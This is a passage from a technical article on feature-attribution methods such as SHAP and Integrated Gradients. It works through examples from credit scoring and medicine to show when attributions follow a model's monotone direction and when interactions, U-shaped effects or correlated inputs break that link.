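An input's SHAP value can rise while the prediction stays the same, even in a monotone model. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 5), raising $x_1$ from 2 to 3 while $x_2$ stays at 1 leaves the output at 1. But the attribution for $x_1$ rises from 1.5 to 2, because SHAP averages over both orders of changing the inputs from their baseline values, and when $x_1$ changes first, $x_2$ is still 5.

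The guarantee also applies only to one example at a time, with its other inputs held fixed. With the suburban flat of 30 square metres as the baseline, area gets a SHAP value of 240 for a central flat of 50 square metres and 220 for a suburban flat of 52. On a dependence plot, the larger flat's dot is therefore lower than the smaller flat's, even though the SHAP curve for each flat rises with area.

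A rising attribution curve also does not prove that the model is monotone. Chen trained a small neural network to predict serious payment problems on the public Give Me Some Credit data set. One borrower had been at least 90 days late three times, 60 to 89 days late once and 30 to 59 days late once. When Chen added another delay of 30 to 59 days, the predicted probability of default fell by 0.015, when it should have risen. The baseline Shapley attribution for such delays still rose, so it did not reveal the fault.

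A falling curve is more informative. If an exact baseline Shapley or marginal SHAP value falls as its input rises, at least one $\Delta_S$ must be negative, so the model is not monotonically increasing in that input. But the drop may occur only for an artificial mixture of the example and a background case, not for the example itself.

### Integrated Gradients can move the wrong way

Integrated Gradients lacks demand monotonicity. Chen illustrates this with a function from Friedman and Moulin's paper,

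$$f(x_1,x_2)=\frac{x_1x_2}{x_1+x_2},$$

with a baseline of (0, 0), where the output is taken as zero. The same formula gives the combined resistance of two resistors in parallel. Raising either resistance raises the total, so the function is increasing in both inputs. Now raise $x_1$ from 1 to 3 and keep $x_2$ at 1:

| $x_1$ | Output | Integrated Gradients for $x_1$ | Baseline Shapley for $x_1$ |
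|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.375 |

The output rises by half, but Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a smaller attribution than before. The slope in $x_1$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}=\frac{x_2^2}{(x_1+x_2)^2},$$

which depends only on the ratio of the two inputs and is therefore constant along any straight line from the baseline. On the line to (1, 1) it is 1/4, and over a distance of 1 that gives 0.25. On the line to (3, 1) it is only 1/16, and over a distance of 3 that gives 0.1875. Changing $x_1$ alters the whole path, including the part near the baseline. Meanwhile, the attribution for $x_2$ rises from 0.25 to 0.5625, although $x_2$ has not changed.

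Baseline Shapley avoids this problem because it moves one input at a time, so raising $x_1$ from 1 to 3 only lengthens the step in which $x_1$ moves. In this example the output is zero whenever either input is zero, so each input gets half of the final output.

*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves that the two methods agree for differentiable additive models and for models that multiply inputs together, such as the rent model, so Integrated Gradients is demand monotone for them too. The methods differ for a term such as $x_1x_2^2$, or for the larger of two inputs. Feng and colleagues found modest differences in simulations with neural networks, but they recommend baseline Shapley for general use because Integrated Gradients does not apply to tree models.

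### Comparing two inputs

Chen proposes weaker requirements that Integrated Gradients does satisfy. The simplest, average individual monotonicity, requires that when all of an example's inputs are at or above the baseline, any input in which the model is increasing has a non-negative attribution. Integrated Gradients meets this requirement because it multiplies the input's non-negative distance from the baseline by an average of non-negative slopes. Baseline Shapley also meets it.

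Other requirements compare two inputs. In credit scoring, a payment more than two months late should count for more than one that is between one and two months late. Let $x_1$ be the number of longer delays and $x_2$ the number of shorter ones. A model of default risk has strong pairwise monotonicity if an extra longer delay always raises the risk at least as much as an extra shorter one:

$$f(x_1+c,\,x_2)\ge f(x_1,\,x_2+c)\quad\text{for all }x_1,\,x_2\text{ and }c>0.$$

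Chen's matching requirement for attributions is that the longer delays get at least as much credit per unit:

$$\frac{\phi_1}{x_1-b_1}\;\ge\;\frac{\phi_2}{x_2-b_2}.$$

Baseline Shapley can fail this test. Chen's example is $\log(1+10x_1+9x_2)$, with a baseline of zero and a borrower who has four longer delays and one shorter delay.

| Method | Longer delays, total | Per delay | Shorter delay |
|---|---|---|---|
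| Baseline Shapley | 2.66 | 0.67 | 1.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3.19 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Under baseline Shapley, a longer delay appears to matter about half as much as a shorter one, although it scores worse in the model. The logarithm is steepest near zero, so when the shorter delay comes first, it covers the steep part alone and adds 2.30. When the four longer delays come first, they share that part and add 3.71 in total, or 0.93 each. Integrated Gradients compares both slopes at the same points along the path, where the slope for longer delays is always 10/9 of the slope for shorter ones.

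The failure also occurred in a neural network that Chen trained on the same credit data and constrained to treat longer delays as worse. For a borrower with two delays of at least 90 days and one of 60 to 89 days, baseline Shapley gave the longest delays a smaller attribution per delay than the shorter one. Integrated Gradients kept the right order.

Totals are safer to compare than amounts per unit. *Explaining Risks* (Chen, 2025) states that, under the Shapley formula, if adding input A always gives at least as high an output as adding input B, whichever other inputs are already known, then A's attribution is at least as large as B's. With a baseline of zero, this applies to a borrower who has at least as many longer delays as shorter ones, provided that the model is increasing in both and has strong pairwise monotonicity. In the logarithm example, the longer delays get the larger total.

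There is also a weak form of pairwise monotonicity, which compares the two inputs only when their values are equal. Chen suggests an admissions model for a science degree that favours improvement in mathematics over verbal skills when an applicant's two scores are the same. Both attribution methods respect this ordering if the baseline is zero for both scores, but an unequal baseline can reverse it. Take

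$$f=4.5x_1-x_1^2+4x_2-x_2^2$$

at (2, 2), where $x_1$ is the mathematics score on an arbitrary scale. With a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions are 5 and 4. With a baseline of (1, 0), they are 1.5 and 4, or 1.5 and 2 per unit. This could happen if the baseline represents students already admitted, who tend to be strong in mathematics. The result is a correct comparison with those students, but not a general ranking of the two skills.

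### Is demand monotonicity always desirable?

Chen argues that it is not, and gives the example of a risk model with a ceiling:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\min(0.2x_1+0.1x_2,\;0.3).$$

At (1, 1), the attributions should be 0.2 and 0.1, because the model is linear up to that point. But someone with four shorter delays and none of the longer ones is already at the ceiling, so a longer delay would add nothing. Chen concludes that at (2, 2) the two kinds of delay should get 0.15 each. The attribution of $x_1$ would then fall from 0.2 to 0.15 even though $x_1$ doubles, which Chen describes as a violation of demand monotonicity.

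This example does not conflict with demand monotonicity, which restricts an input's attribution only when that input rises and the others stay fixed. Here, both inputs have changed. Baseline Shapley, which satisfies demand monotonicity, shows the same pattern at slightly larger inputs. At (3, 3), either kind of delay alone is enough to reach the ceiling, and each gets an attribution of 0.15.

When several inputs rise together, all of their attributions can fall. *On Demand Responsiveness in Additive Cost Sharing* (Moulin and Sprumont, 2004) shows that this can happen under both the Shapley-Shubik and Aumann-Shapley methods. Suppose a lender's rule outputs 1 if a couple has a bank account and their two incomes add up to at least 2, and 0 otherwise. The baseline is no income and no account. If each partner earns 1, all three inputs are necessary for an output of 1, and baseline Shapley gives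 each of them 1/3. If each partner earns 2, the account and either income are enough. Each income's attribution then falls to 1/6 and the account's rises to 2/3, even though a higher income never lowers the rule's output.

However, no additive method that gives nothing to irrelevant inputs can satisfy both demand monotonicity and Chen's comparison per unit for all models. Suppose a model depends only on the sum of its inputs. Strong pairwise monotonicity then holds in both directions, so Chen's requirement forces every unit to get the same attribution. This is average cost pricing, which Friedman and Moulin proved incompatible with demand monotonicity for such methods.

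The better choice depends on the question. Demand monotonicity matters for checking whether an input's attribution moves in the right direction as the input changes. Integrated Gradients is more reliable for deciding which kind of late payment the model treats as worse, if the model is differentiable, but comparing the model's outputs directly is simpler.

Chen also suggests explaining a change over time by using the borrower's own earlier record as the baseline. If the only change is one more late payment, then by completeness, that payment's attribution is the entire change in predicted risk. The attribution is then the effect of a finite change, and in a monotone model it has the right sign.

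### What the guarantee is worth in credit scoring

Lenders have a practical reason to want monotone models. Chen notes that US lenders must explain their decision when they use a machine-learning model to refuse an application. That explanation would be hard to defend if it showed a smaller penalty for missed payments after the borrower missed another one. If the model is monotone, demand monotonicity rules this out for a borrower whose other inputs stay the same.

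Developers can impose that condition during training. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, three widely used libraries for boosted trees, let developers specify that predicted risk must never fall, or never rise, as a given input increases. XGBoost and LightGBM do this mainly by rejecting splits that break the rule and by limiting the values at the ends of the branches. The constraint then applies to every combination of inputs, including the artificial mixtures of applicant and background values in the SHAP calculation, as the proof requires.

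The constraint can reduce accuracy. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured this loss on five public data sets with all three libraries. Koklev paired each constrained model with an unconstrained one, using the same training and test data and searching the same settings for both. The main measure was the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. Koklev also used the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, for which lower is better. The table shows relative changes, averaged over the three libraries.

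| Data set | Training examples | Constrained inputs | Fall in AUC | Rise in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

Requiring monotonicity barely reduced performance on the two largest data sets. On the German data, the change was too noisy to distinguish from zero. Performance fell most for the Polish bankruptcy models, especially in the quality of their probabilities. Koklev suggests that 41 constraints were too many for a data set of that size. Some of the financial ratios may also have had no consistent direction of effect, and five data sets are too few to separate these explanations.

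The guarantee applies only to constrained inputs. Koklev constrained only numeric inputs with a clear economic direction and advises leaving ambiguous ones, such as age, unconstrained. Five of the eight inputs in the Lending Club models therefore had no guarantee.

Koklev also trained XGBoost models with every constraint reversed, so that, for example, a higher income could only raise the predicted risk of default. AUC fell by an average of 8.6%, compared with 0.9% under the original constraints, and on Give Me Some Credit it fell by 21.2%. On the German data the fall was 2.5%, which was within the range of chance, so a test of accuracy could have missed the mistake. SHAP would not have revealed it either, because the SHAP curve for income follows the reversed model and can never slope downwards. When a developer has imposed a direction, a SHAP curve that agrees with it is not evidence that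 the data support that direction.

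## Interactions, U-shaped effects and nearly monotone dependencies

Even when a model's output mostly rises with an input, it usually falls in some places unless the model was trained with a monotonicity constraint. If all these drops are small, any drops in the SHAP curve will also be small. But if the output falls steeply for a minority of examples, the SHAP curves for those examples may still rise.

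### Small drops stay small

Suppose that no increase in input $i$ lowers the output by more than $e$, whatever the other inputs are. The proof of demand monotonicity writes the change in a SHAP value as a weighted sum of changes in output, $\Delta_S$. In a monotone model each $\Delta_S$ is at least zero. Here each is at least $-e$. The weights $w_S$ are shares of the possible orders, so they sum to one, and

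$$\phi_i(x_i+c,\,x_{-i})-\phi_i(x_i,\,x_{-i})=\sum_{S}w_S\,\Delta_S\;\ge\;-e\sum_S w_S=-e.$$

Averaging over background examples preserves the bound, so increasing the input never lowers its marginal SHAP value by more than $e$. This follows easily from the averaging argument and is not a published theorem.

If a credit score dips by at most 0.1 points as income rises, for example, the SHAP value for income never falls by more than 0.1. No tighter bound holds in general, because in a model that adds up a separate term for each input, the SHAP curve has the same shape as the model's response and dips by the full 0.1. A similar bound holds for the total decrease. If no real or artificial applicant's score falls by more than 10 points in total over the whole range of incomes, the SHAP curve doesn't either.

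Small dips can still hide small effects. Suppose that raising the input increases this example's output by $r$. That change has a weight of $1/d$ in the sum, and every other term could be as low as $-e$, so the SHAP value changes by at least

$$\frac{r-(d-1)\,e}{d}.$$

With ten inputs and $e=0.1$, a raise that adds 5 points to an applicant's score must increase the SHAP value for income by at least 0.41. If the raise adds only 0.5 points, the lower limit on the change is −0.04, so the SHAP value could fall slightly.

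The bound $e$ must also hold for the artificial mixtures of example and background data that SHAP feeds to the model. An analyst who measures drops only for real applicants may miss a larger drop among these mixtures. A better way to check is to replace a random selection of an applicant's other inputs with those of a background applicant, vary income, and record the largest drop over many such mixtures.

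### When the exceptions are whole examples

The bound says little about a model that responds strongly in the opposite direction for a few examples, because $e$ is then large. Suppose a model predicts a patient's benefit from a drug as

$$f=x_1x_2,$$

where $x_1$ is the dose and $x_2$ is the benefit per unit of dose, which is negative for patients whom the drug harms. The model's slope in the dose is $x_2$.

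SHAP averages over two orders. If $x_2$ is already known, an extra unit of dose adds $x_2$ to the output. If it is unknown, the background patients supply its value, and the extra unit adds their mean, $\mu_2$. The slope of the SHAP curve is therefore

$$\frac{\partial\phi_1}{\partial x_1}=\tfrac12\,(x_2+\mu_2).$$

With $\mu_2=1$, this gives:

| Patient's $x_2$ | Model's slope | Slope of the SHAP curve |
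|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| 0.2 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | +3 | +2 |

For the patient with $x_2 = -0.5$, a higher dose lowers the predicted benefit but raises the SHAP value for dose. If $x_2$ has a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the predicted benefit falls with the dose for about 15.9% of patients. The SHAP curve rises despite this fall for patients with $x_2$ between −1 and 0, who make up 13.6% of all patients and about 86% of those whose predicted benefit falls. The SHAP curve therefore shows the right direction for the other 86.4% of all patients. Assuming that a higher dose always helps would be right for 84.1%.

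The SHAP slope lies halfway between the patient's own slope and the average slope, so for minority cases it is pulled towards the majority's direction. Even when SHAP gets a patient's direction right, it distorts the size of the effect. The SHAP slope is three times the patient's own slope for the patient at 0.2 and a third too small for the patient at 3.

SHAP does better when the effects in opposing groups average to zero. With $\mu_2=0$, the SHAP slope is $x_2/2$, which has the right sign for everyone. Goldstein and colleagues' simulation has opposing slopes of +5 and −5. If a model learned these slopes exactly, its SHAP curves would have slopes of +2.5 for one group and −2.5 for the other.

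### Exceptions that depend on several inputs

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, give a formula that explains this halving. It splits a prediction into an average, a main effect $f_i$ for each input, an interaction $f_{ij}$ for each pair, and further terms for larger groups. Under marginal SHAP, the main effect is the change in the average output when only that input is known. A pair's interaction is whatever the two main effects leave unexplained when both inputs are known. The SHAP value is then

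$$\phi_i=f_i+\frac12\sum_{j}f_{ij}+\frac13\sum_{j<k}f_{ijk}+\dots$$

SHAP splits each interaction equally among its inputs. In the drug model, the main effect of dose has a slope of $\mu_2$ and the interaction has a slope of $x_2-\mu_2$. The true slope is their sum, $x_2$, but the SHAP value of dose includes only half of the interaction. When an interaction involves three inputs, each input gets only a third of it, so exceptions that depend on several conditions are harder to see.

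For example, suppose a credit score rises by 1 point per thousand dollars of income, except for applicants who are self-employed and have also moved recently. For them it falls by 1 point. If each trait applies to 10% of applicants and the two are independent, the exception covers 1% of applicants. For one of them, the effect of an extra thousand dollars depends on which traits are already known:

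| Already known | Average change in score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neither trait | +0.98 | 1/3 |
| Self-employed | +0.80 | 1/6 |
| Moved recently | +0.80 | 1/6 |
| Both traits | −1.00 | 1/3 |

The weighted sum is +0.26, so the SHAP curve rises for every applicant in this group even though their scores fall. If self-employment alone reversed the effect, the slope of the SHAP curve would be −0.1 (the average of +0.8 and −1), which has the right sign but is a tenth of the right size.

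Interactions can also cancel each other out. Bordt and von Luxburg note that an input may get a SHAP value of zero even though it takes part in several interactions. The slope can be zero for the same reason. Take $f=x_1x_2-x_1x_3x_4$ with a baseline of zero for every input, and an example with $x_2=2$, $x_3=3$ and $x_4=1$. The output falls by 1 per unit of $x_1$, but the SHAP slope is $\tfrac12\cdot2-\tfrac13\cdot3=0$, so the curve is flat.

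### Checking for interactions

If a model has no interactions, its marginal SHAP curves differ from its response only by a constant. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that this holds for curves of any shape, even if the inputs are correlated. They also trained an additive model on travel data and computed KernelSHAP values for it with the default software. The values for the input they plotted lay almost exactly on the model's curve, so approximation error was small in that case.

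Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, prove a related result for conditional SHAP and propose training an additive model on the same data as a check. If it matches the original model's accuracy, or can reproduce its predictions, they consider SHAP generally trustworthy for that data set. On hourly bicycle rentals, a neural network had a normalised squared error of 6.6%, compared with 17.4% for an additive model. Adding interactions among small groups of inputs, including an important one between the hour and whether it was a working day, reduced the additive model's error to 6.2%. On photographs of 200 bird species, an image classifier was right 65.0% of the time, compared with 33.2% for an additive version.

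Comparing accuracy is the weaker version of this check, because a model can contain interactions that don't improve its accuracy. Bordt and von Luxburg found this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar training examples. It tended to be less accurate than an additive model but had a very high degree of interaction, so matching its accuracy with an additive model would reveal little about its SHAP values. Training the additive model to reproduce the original model's predictions, and measuring the remaining error, avoids this problem. Even then, a small average error could hide large errors for a rare group like the 1% of applicants above.

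*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) looks for reversals by comparing an input's standalone effect, when all the other inputs come from background data, with its effect in context, when they come from the example. With two inputs, the marginal SHAP value is the average of the two effects. Suppose the patient with $x_2=-0.5$ takes a dose of 2, the mean dose is 1, and the two inputs are independent. The dose has a standalone effect of +1 and an effect in context of −0.5, so its SHAP value is +0.25. Oh labels an input "reversed" if the two effects have opposite signs and both are large enough to matter. Other labels include "amplified", for an input whose effect is stronger in context, and "gated", for one whose effect another input switches off.

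Oh applied the labels to eight real data sets and six types of model. Among pairs of inputs with nearly identical SHAP values, 45–57% had different labels. Most differences need not involve a reversal, so this is not an error rate for direction. It does show that little about an input's role can be inferred from a single SHAP value. In a model of medical insurance costs, smoking had a large standalone effect. Its interaction with the other inputs added to that effect on one side of a body mass index of 30 and subtracted from it on the other. Because SHAP assigns part of this interaction to other inputs, the SHAP values for smoking understate the difference between the two groups.

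### U-shaped effects

A U-shaped effect can mislead readers even when SHAP describes the model perfectly. Suppose predicted risk is lowest at a moderate body mass index and rises towards both extremes, with no interactions. The SHAP curve then falls and rises exactly where the model's output does. But very thin and very heavy people both have positive SHAP values, although gaining weight lowers the predicted risk for the first group and raises it for the second. In a beeswarm plot, red and blue dots both lie on the right, with the intermediate colours on the left.

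An input with a U-shaped effect has no single direction, yet it can rank first in importance. One example is $X_1$ in the model $a(X_1^2-\mathbb{E}[X_1^2])+cX_2$ from Kim and colleagues. If both inputs are normally distributed with mean zero and variance one, and $a=c=1$, the mean absolute SHAP values are about 0.97 for $X_1$ and 0.80 for $X_2$. The regression coefficient of $X_1$ is still $a\,\mathbb{E}[X_1^3]=0$, because positive and negative values of $X_1^3$ cancel.

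The cancellation depends on the data as well as the model. If $X_1$ is normally distributed around a mean of $m$ instead of zero, the best-fitting line through $X_1^2$ has a slope of $2m$. With the same model, $X_1$ would then seem to have a positive effect in a population with a mean of 1 and a negative effect in one with a mean of −1.

If the lowest point of the U differs between examples, the SHAP curve itself can be wrong. Suppose a model predicts a person's discomfort as the square of the gap between the room's temperature, $x_1$, and the person's preferred temperature, $x_2$. The predicted discomfort is lowest at $x_2$, but the SHAP curve for room temperature has a slope of

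$$2\left(x_1-\frac{x_2+\mu_2}{2}\right),$$

so it is lowest halfway between the person's preference and the average preference. For someone who prefers 24 degrees in a population that prefers 20 on average, the curve turns at 22. Between 22 and 24 degrees, warming the room lowers the predicted discomfort, but the SHAP value rises.

### How often a linear summary finds a direction

Kim and colleagues also tested how often the most important inputs have a clear overall direction. They count a direction as clear if the 95% confidence interval for the input's coefficient in their linear regression on the model's output excludes zero. The percentages below describe these coefficients, not how often SHAP values have the right sign.

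In their simulations with known effects, two inputs had linear effects, one had a symmetric U-shaped effect, and two acted only through an interaction. The others were a correlated stand-in, a redundant mixture and pure noise. Each of the 100 replications had 2,500 observations, with 1,200 of them used for the explanation. The regression wrongly assigned a strong direction to about 7% of the inputs that had none. The rankings by SHAP importance and by coefficient size had a correlation of only 0.46, so importance was a poor guide to the strength of a linear direction.

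Kim and colleagues ran two further experiments on seven real data sets, using random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. In one, they trained the forests on the original outcomes and repeated the analysis 20 times per data set. In the other, they kept the real inputs but generated outcomes from a known formula with linear, curved, wave-shaped and interaction terms. They ran 30 replications of this second experiment and checked whether the coefficients had the same signs as those from the same regression on the full sample.

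| Data set | Top inputs with a clear direction | Fidelity ($R^2$ of the linear summary) | Signs recovered, generated outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike Sharing | 64% | 0.398 | 90.7% |
| Air Quality | 81% | 0.959 | 100% |
| California Housing | 88% | 0.796 | 74.7% |
| Energy Efficiency | 88% | 0.930 | 92.7% |
| Concrete Strength | 98% | 0.611 | 100% |
| Airfoil Noise | 100% | 0.635 | 100% |
| Power Plant | 100% | 0.976 | 96.7% |

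On California Housing, about a quarter of the signs changed between the explanation sample and the full sample. Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment with the original outcomes, resampling the explanation data 50 times per replication, and the coefficients were again least stable on this dataset. In one example, average household occupancy was the second most important input according to SHAP, but its standardised coefficient was −0.028, with a confidence interval from −0.122 to 0.066. Median income, the most important input, had a stable coefficient of +0.78. The regression doesn't show whether the effect of occupancy is U-shaped, differs between districts or comes mostly from a few unusual values.

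A clear direction in this sense can still be a poor description of the model. On Airfoil Noise, every selected input had a clear direction, although the linear summary left more than a third of the variation in the model's output unexplained. The share of inputs with a clear direction also depends on the analyst's choices. In a separate check on Bike Sharing, all of the top three inputs had a clear direction, but only 74% of the top five did. For Concrete Strength, increasing the explanation sample from 100 to 300 examples raised the share from 83% to 100%. Larger samples give narrower confidence intervals, so with enough data even a tiny average slope counts as clear.

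The share also varied with the type of model. On Bike Sharing, it was 74% for boosted trees, 58% for a neural network and 68% for a support vector machine.

### Interaction values and their cost

One remedy is to report interactions separately instead of dividing them among the inputs. In the rent model with the suburban flat as the baseline, SHAP attributes 240 to area and 160 to location. When the interaction is reported separately, area alone gets 200, location alone gets 120 and the pair gets 80.

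To recover the direction for one example, the reader has to add the whole interaction to the main effect. For the patient with $x_2=-0.5$, the main effect of dose has a slope of +1 and the interaction has a slope of −1.5, so the two slopes add up to the true slope of −0.5. The SHAP Python package stores half of each pair's interaction in each of two matching cells, so the reader must add both. Summing a single row only gives the ordinary SHAP value.

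Bordt and von Luxburg prove that marginal interaction values for groups of up to $n$ inputs recover the separate terms of any model whose interactions involve at most $n$ inputs. If the model has larger interactions, the values for smaller groups include their effects. Values for pairs would therefore not fully correct the curve for the self-employed applicants who had recently moved, because their exception involves three inputs.

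The amount of computation grows quickly as the groups get larger. A model with 14 inputs has 91 pairs, and one with 54 inputs has 1,431 pairs and 24,804 groups of three. Computing exact values for an arbitrary model takes exponentially many evaluations, and sampling the background data adds error. Bordt and von Luxburg tried to recover an artificial checkerboard pattern that depended on several inputs at once. With enough samples, they could estimate a three-way interaction precisely. They could reliably detect a seven-way interaction, but estimating it precisely would have taken too many samples to be practical. With too few samples, the estimates included false effects for smaller groups, which a reader could mistake for a direction.

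Tree models allow faster methods. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, timed a model with 1,000 trees and 14 inputs on an ordinary processor. The standard TreeSHAP algorithm took about 8 milliseconds per person for ordinary SHAP values and 325 for all pairwise interactions. Their new algorithm took 1.3 and 24 milliseconds for the same tasks. Three-way interactions still took 38 seconds per person, in a slower Python version. Both algorithms compute path-dependent values, which the bound for nearly monotone models does not cover.

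For other kinds of model, *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) uses a tree model as a stand-in and computes the stand-in's interactions exactly. The time per interaction grows in proportion to the number of nodes in the trees. But the stand-in's directions may differ from the original model's, especially for rare groups that the stand-in fits poorly.

Interaction values can also be ambiguous. Oh describes two cases that can have the same interaction value. In the first, either of two conditions is enough to satisfy a rule, and both hold. In the second, a rule needs both conditions, and one fails, which blocks the other. In Oh's tests, combining the interaction values with the effect of the remaining inputs separated such cases well.

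Running the model twice, with the original input and with the raised one, shows exactly whether raising that input raises one prediction, and it takes less computation than interaction values. Interaction values are more useful for finding out which other input reverses the direction of the effect.

Another remedy is to divide the examples into groups in which an input's effect is more uniform. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) recommends this for average curves, including SHAP dependence plots. The software package *Effector* (2024) scores how much the effects for individual examples vary around each average curve and uses the scores to choose splits.

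Splitting can also correct the SHAP curves if each group has its own background data. In the drug model, the mean $x_2$ among patients with a negative $x_2$ is about −0.53. With only these patients as background data, the SHAP slope is $(x_2-0.53)/2$, which is negative for every patient in the group. The slope for the remaining patients stays positive, so one split at zero corrects the direction for all of the 13.6% of patients for whom it was wrong. In practice, the analyst first has to find the input and the threshold that separate the groups.

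## Correlated inputs and the choice of how to remove a feature

The guarantee for monotone models and the bound for nearly monotone ones apply to marginal SHAP. Under conditional SHAP, raising an input also changes the likely values of the inputs correlated with it, so its SHAP value can move in the opposite direction to the model's output. Researchers disagree about which version is better. Common software computes both, as well as a path-dependent version for trees.

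### Why conditional SHAP loses the guarantee

Suppose input $i$ rises from $x_i$ to $x_i+c$. For a set $S$ of other known inputs, let $X_R$ be the remaining ones, which are absent. The output $v(S)$ stays the same, because input $i$ is absent from it. The output $v(S\cup\{i\})$ changes by

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_i+c,x_S,X_R)-f(x_i,x_S,X_R)\mid x_i+c,\,x_S\bigr]}_{\text{response of the model}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_i,x_S,X_R)\mid x_i+c,\,x_S\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_i,x_S,X_R)\mid x_i,\,x_S\bigr]}_{\text{new inference about the absent inputs}}.$$

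If the model is increasing in input $i$, the first part is at least zero. The second part can have either sign, and marginal SHAP does not contain it.

Two inputs are enough to reverse the direction. Suppose $f=b_1x_1+b_2x_2$, where both inputs have a standard normal distribution and their correlation is $r$. The expected value of either input is then $r$ times the value of the other. The contribution of $x_1$ depends on the order:

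| Order | Contribution of $x_1$ | Slope in $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | $(b_1+rb_2)\,x_1$ | $b_1+rb_2$ |
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | $b_1\,(x_1-rx_2)$ | $b_1$ |

The average of the two contributions is the conditional SHAP value, which van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) also derive in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*:

$$\phi_1=b_1x_1+\frac r2\,(b_2x_1-b_1x_2).$$

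The slope of the SHAP curve for $x_1$ is therefore $b_1+rb_2/2$, while the model's slope is $b_1$.

For example, let $x_1$ be an applicant's spending and $x_2$ the applicant's income, both measured in standard deviations from the mean. People who earn more tend to spend more, with a correlation of 0.8. A lender's score falls by 0.2 per unit of spending and rises by 1 per unit of income. The slope of the SHAP curve for spending is then −0.2 + 0.8/2 = +0.2. The table shows an applicant with an average income at three levels of spending.

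| Spending | Score | Conditional SHAP, spending | Conditional SHAP, income | Marginal SHAP, spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −0.4 | +0.4 | −0.8 | −0.4 |

In the last row, only the high spending makes the score lower than average, yet conditional SHAP gives spending +0.4 and income −0.8. High spending alone suggests a high income, which raises the expected score. Learning that income is only average then lowers the expected score, so income gets a negative value.

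In this model, the reversal begins once the correlation exceeds 0.4. Weak effects are the most easily reversed. At a correlation of 0.8, any coefficient for spending between −0.4 and 0 produces a rising SHAP curve. The dots in a dependence plot would also rise, by an average of 0.26 per unit of spending, so the plot would not reveal the problem.

The guarantee can still hold when inputs are correlated. If the model is increasing in every input, and a higher value of one input always makes higher values of the absent ones more likely, then the second part of the change is never negative either. The guarantee can fail when an input that raises the output is positively correlated with one that lowers it.

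Sundararajan and Najmi prove that conditional SHAP can violate demand monotonicity with an even smaller example. The model is $f=100x+y$, and the data have three equally common cases: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). When $x$ is 1, raising $y$ from 0 to 1 increases the output from 100 to 101, but the conditional SHAP value of $y$ falls from about +16.1 to −7.9. In these data, $y=0$ occurs only when $x=1$, which adds 100 to the output, so knowing that $y=0$ raises the expected output.

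### Credit for inputs that the model ignores

If $b_1=0$, the model ignores $x_1$, but the conditional SHAP value of $x_1$ is still $rb_2x_1/2$. If the lender removes spending from the model, so that the score equals income, an applicant whose spending is 1 still gets a SHAP value of +0.4 for spending and might conclude that spending more would help.

The same thing happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression, using a method that sets weak coefficients to zero. The model used only three of the ten inputs, yet the other seven all received non-zero conditional SHAP values. They warn that someone auditing the model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses an input it ignores.

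In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) describe a possible benefit of giving credit to inputs a model doesn't use. They predicted five-year mortality from survey data on 25,535 Americans and left body mass index out of the model. Conditional SHAP still gave it credit because it correlates with inputs the model does use, such as waist circumference. If developers have excluded a sensitive trait, such credit could show that the model relies on proxies for it, although Chen and colleagues note that an analysis of correlations could show this too. A non-zero conditional SHAP value indicates only that the input carries information about the prediction, so changing the input might not change the output.

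Conditional SHAP values also depend on which inputs the analyst lists. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* proves that adding an exact copy of one input can change the values of all the others, even if every prediction stays the same. In the lender's model, suppose the data include both annual and monthly income. Spending then comes before both in a third of the orders instead of half, so the slope of its SHAP curve falls from +0.2 to +0.07. With four copies of income, the slope is −0.04, which has the right sign only because the analyst listed the same information four times.

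### The case for marginal SHAP

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal SHAP on causal grounds. They distinguish an applicant's real income from the income figure entered into the lender's program. Real income and spending may affect each other or share a cause, but the program's inputs affect only its output, so changing the spending figure leaves the income figure unchanged.

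Observing a value is different from setting it. Observing high spending is evidence of a high income, but setting the spending input to a high value is not, because the intervention breaks the link between spending and income. To find the effect of setting some inputs, one should therefore draw the others from their usual joint distribution, regardless of the values set. This gives the value function of marginal SHAP. The argument assumes only that the inputs cause the program's output, and requires no knowledge of causes in the outside world.

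Their main example has two binary inputs that are always equal, and a model that returns the first. Conditional SHAP gives the unused second input +1/4 when both are 1 and −1/4 when both are 0, while marginal SHAP gives it zero. On this view, Lundberg and Lee were wrong in their original definition of SHAP but right in the approximation they used to compute it.

Janzing and colleagues also reply to an objection from Sundararajan and Najmi, who found that two inputs with the same value and the same role in the model can get different attributions. This happens under both versions if the inputs have different averages in the data. Janzing and colleagues see no problem, since the input further from its average does more to move the prediction away from the average prediction.

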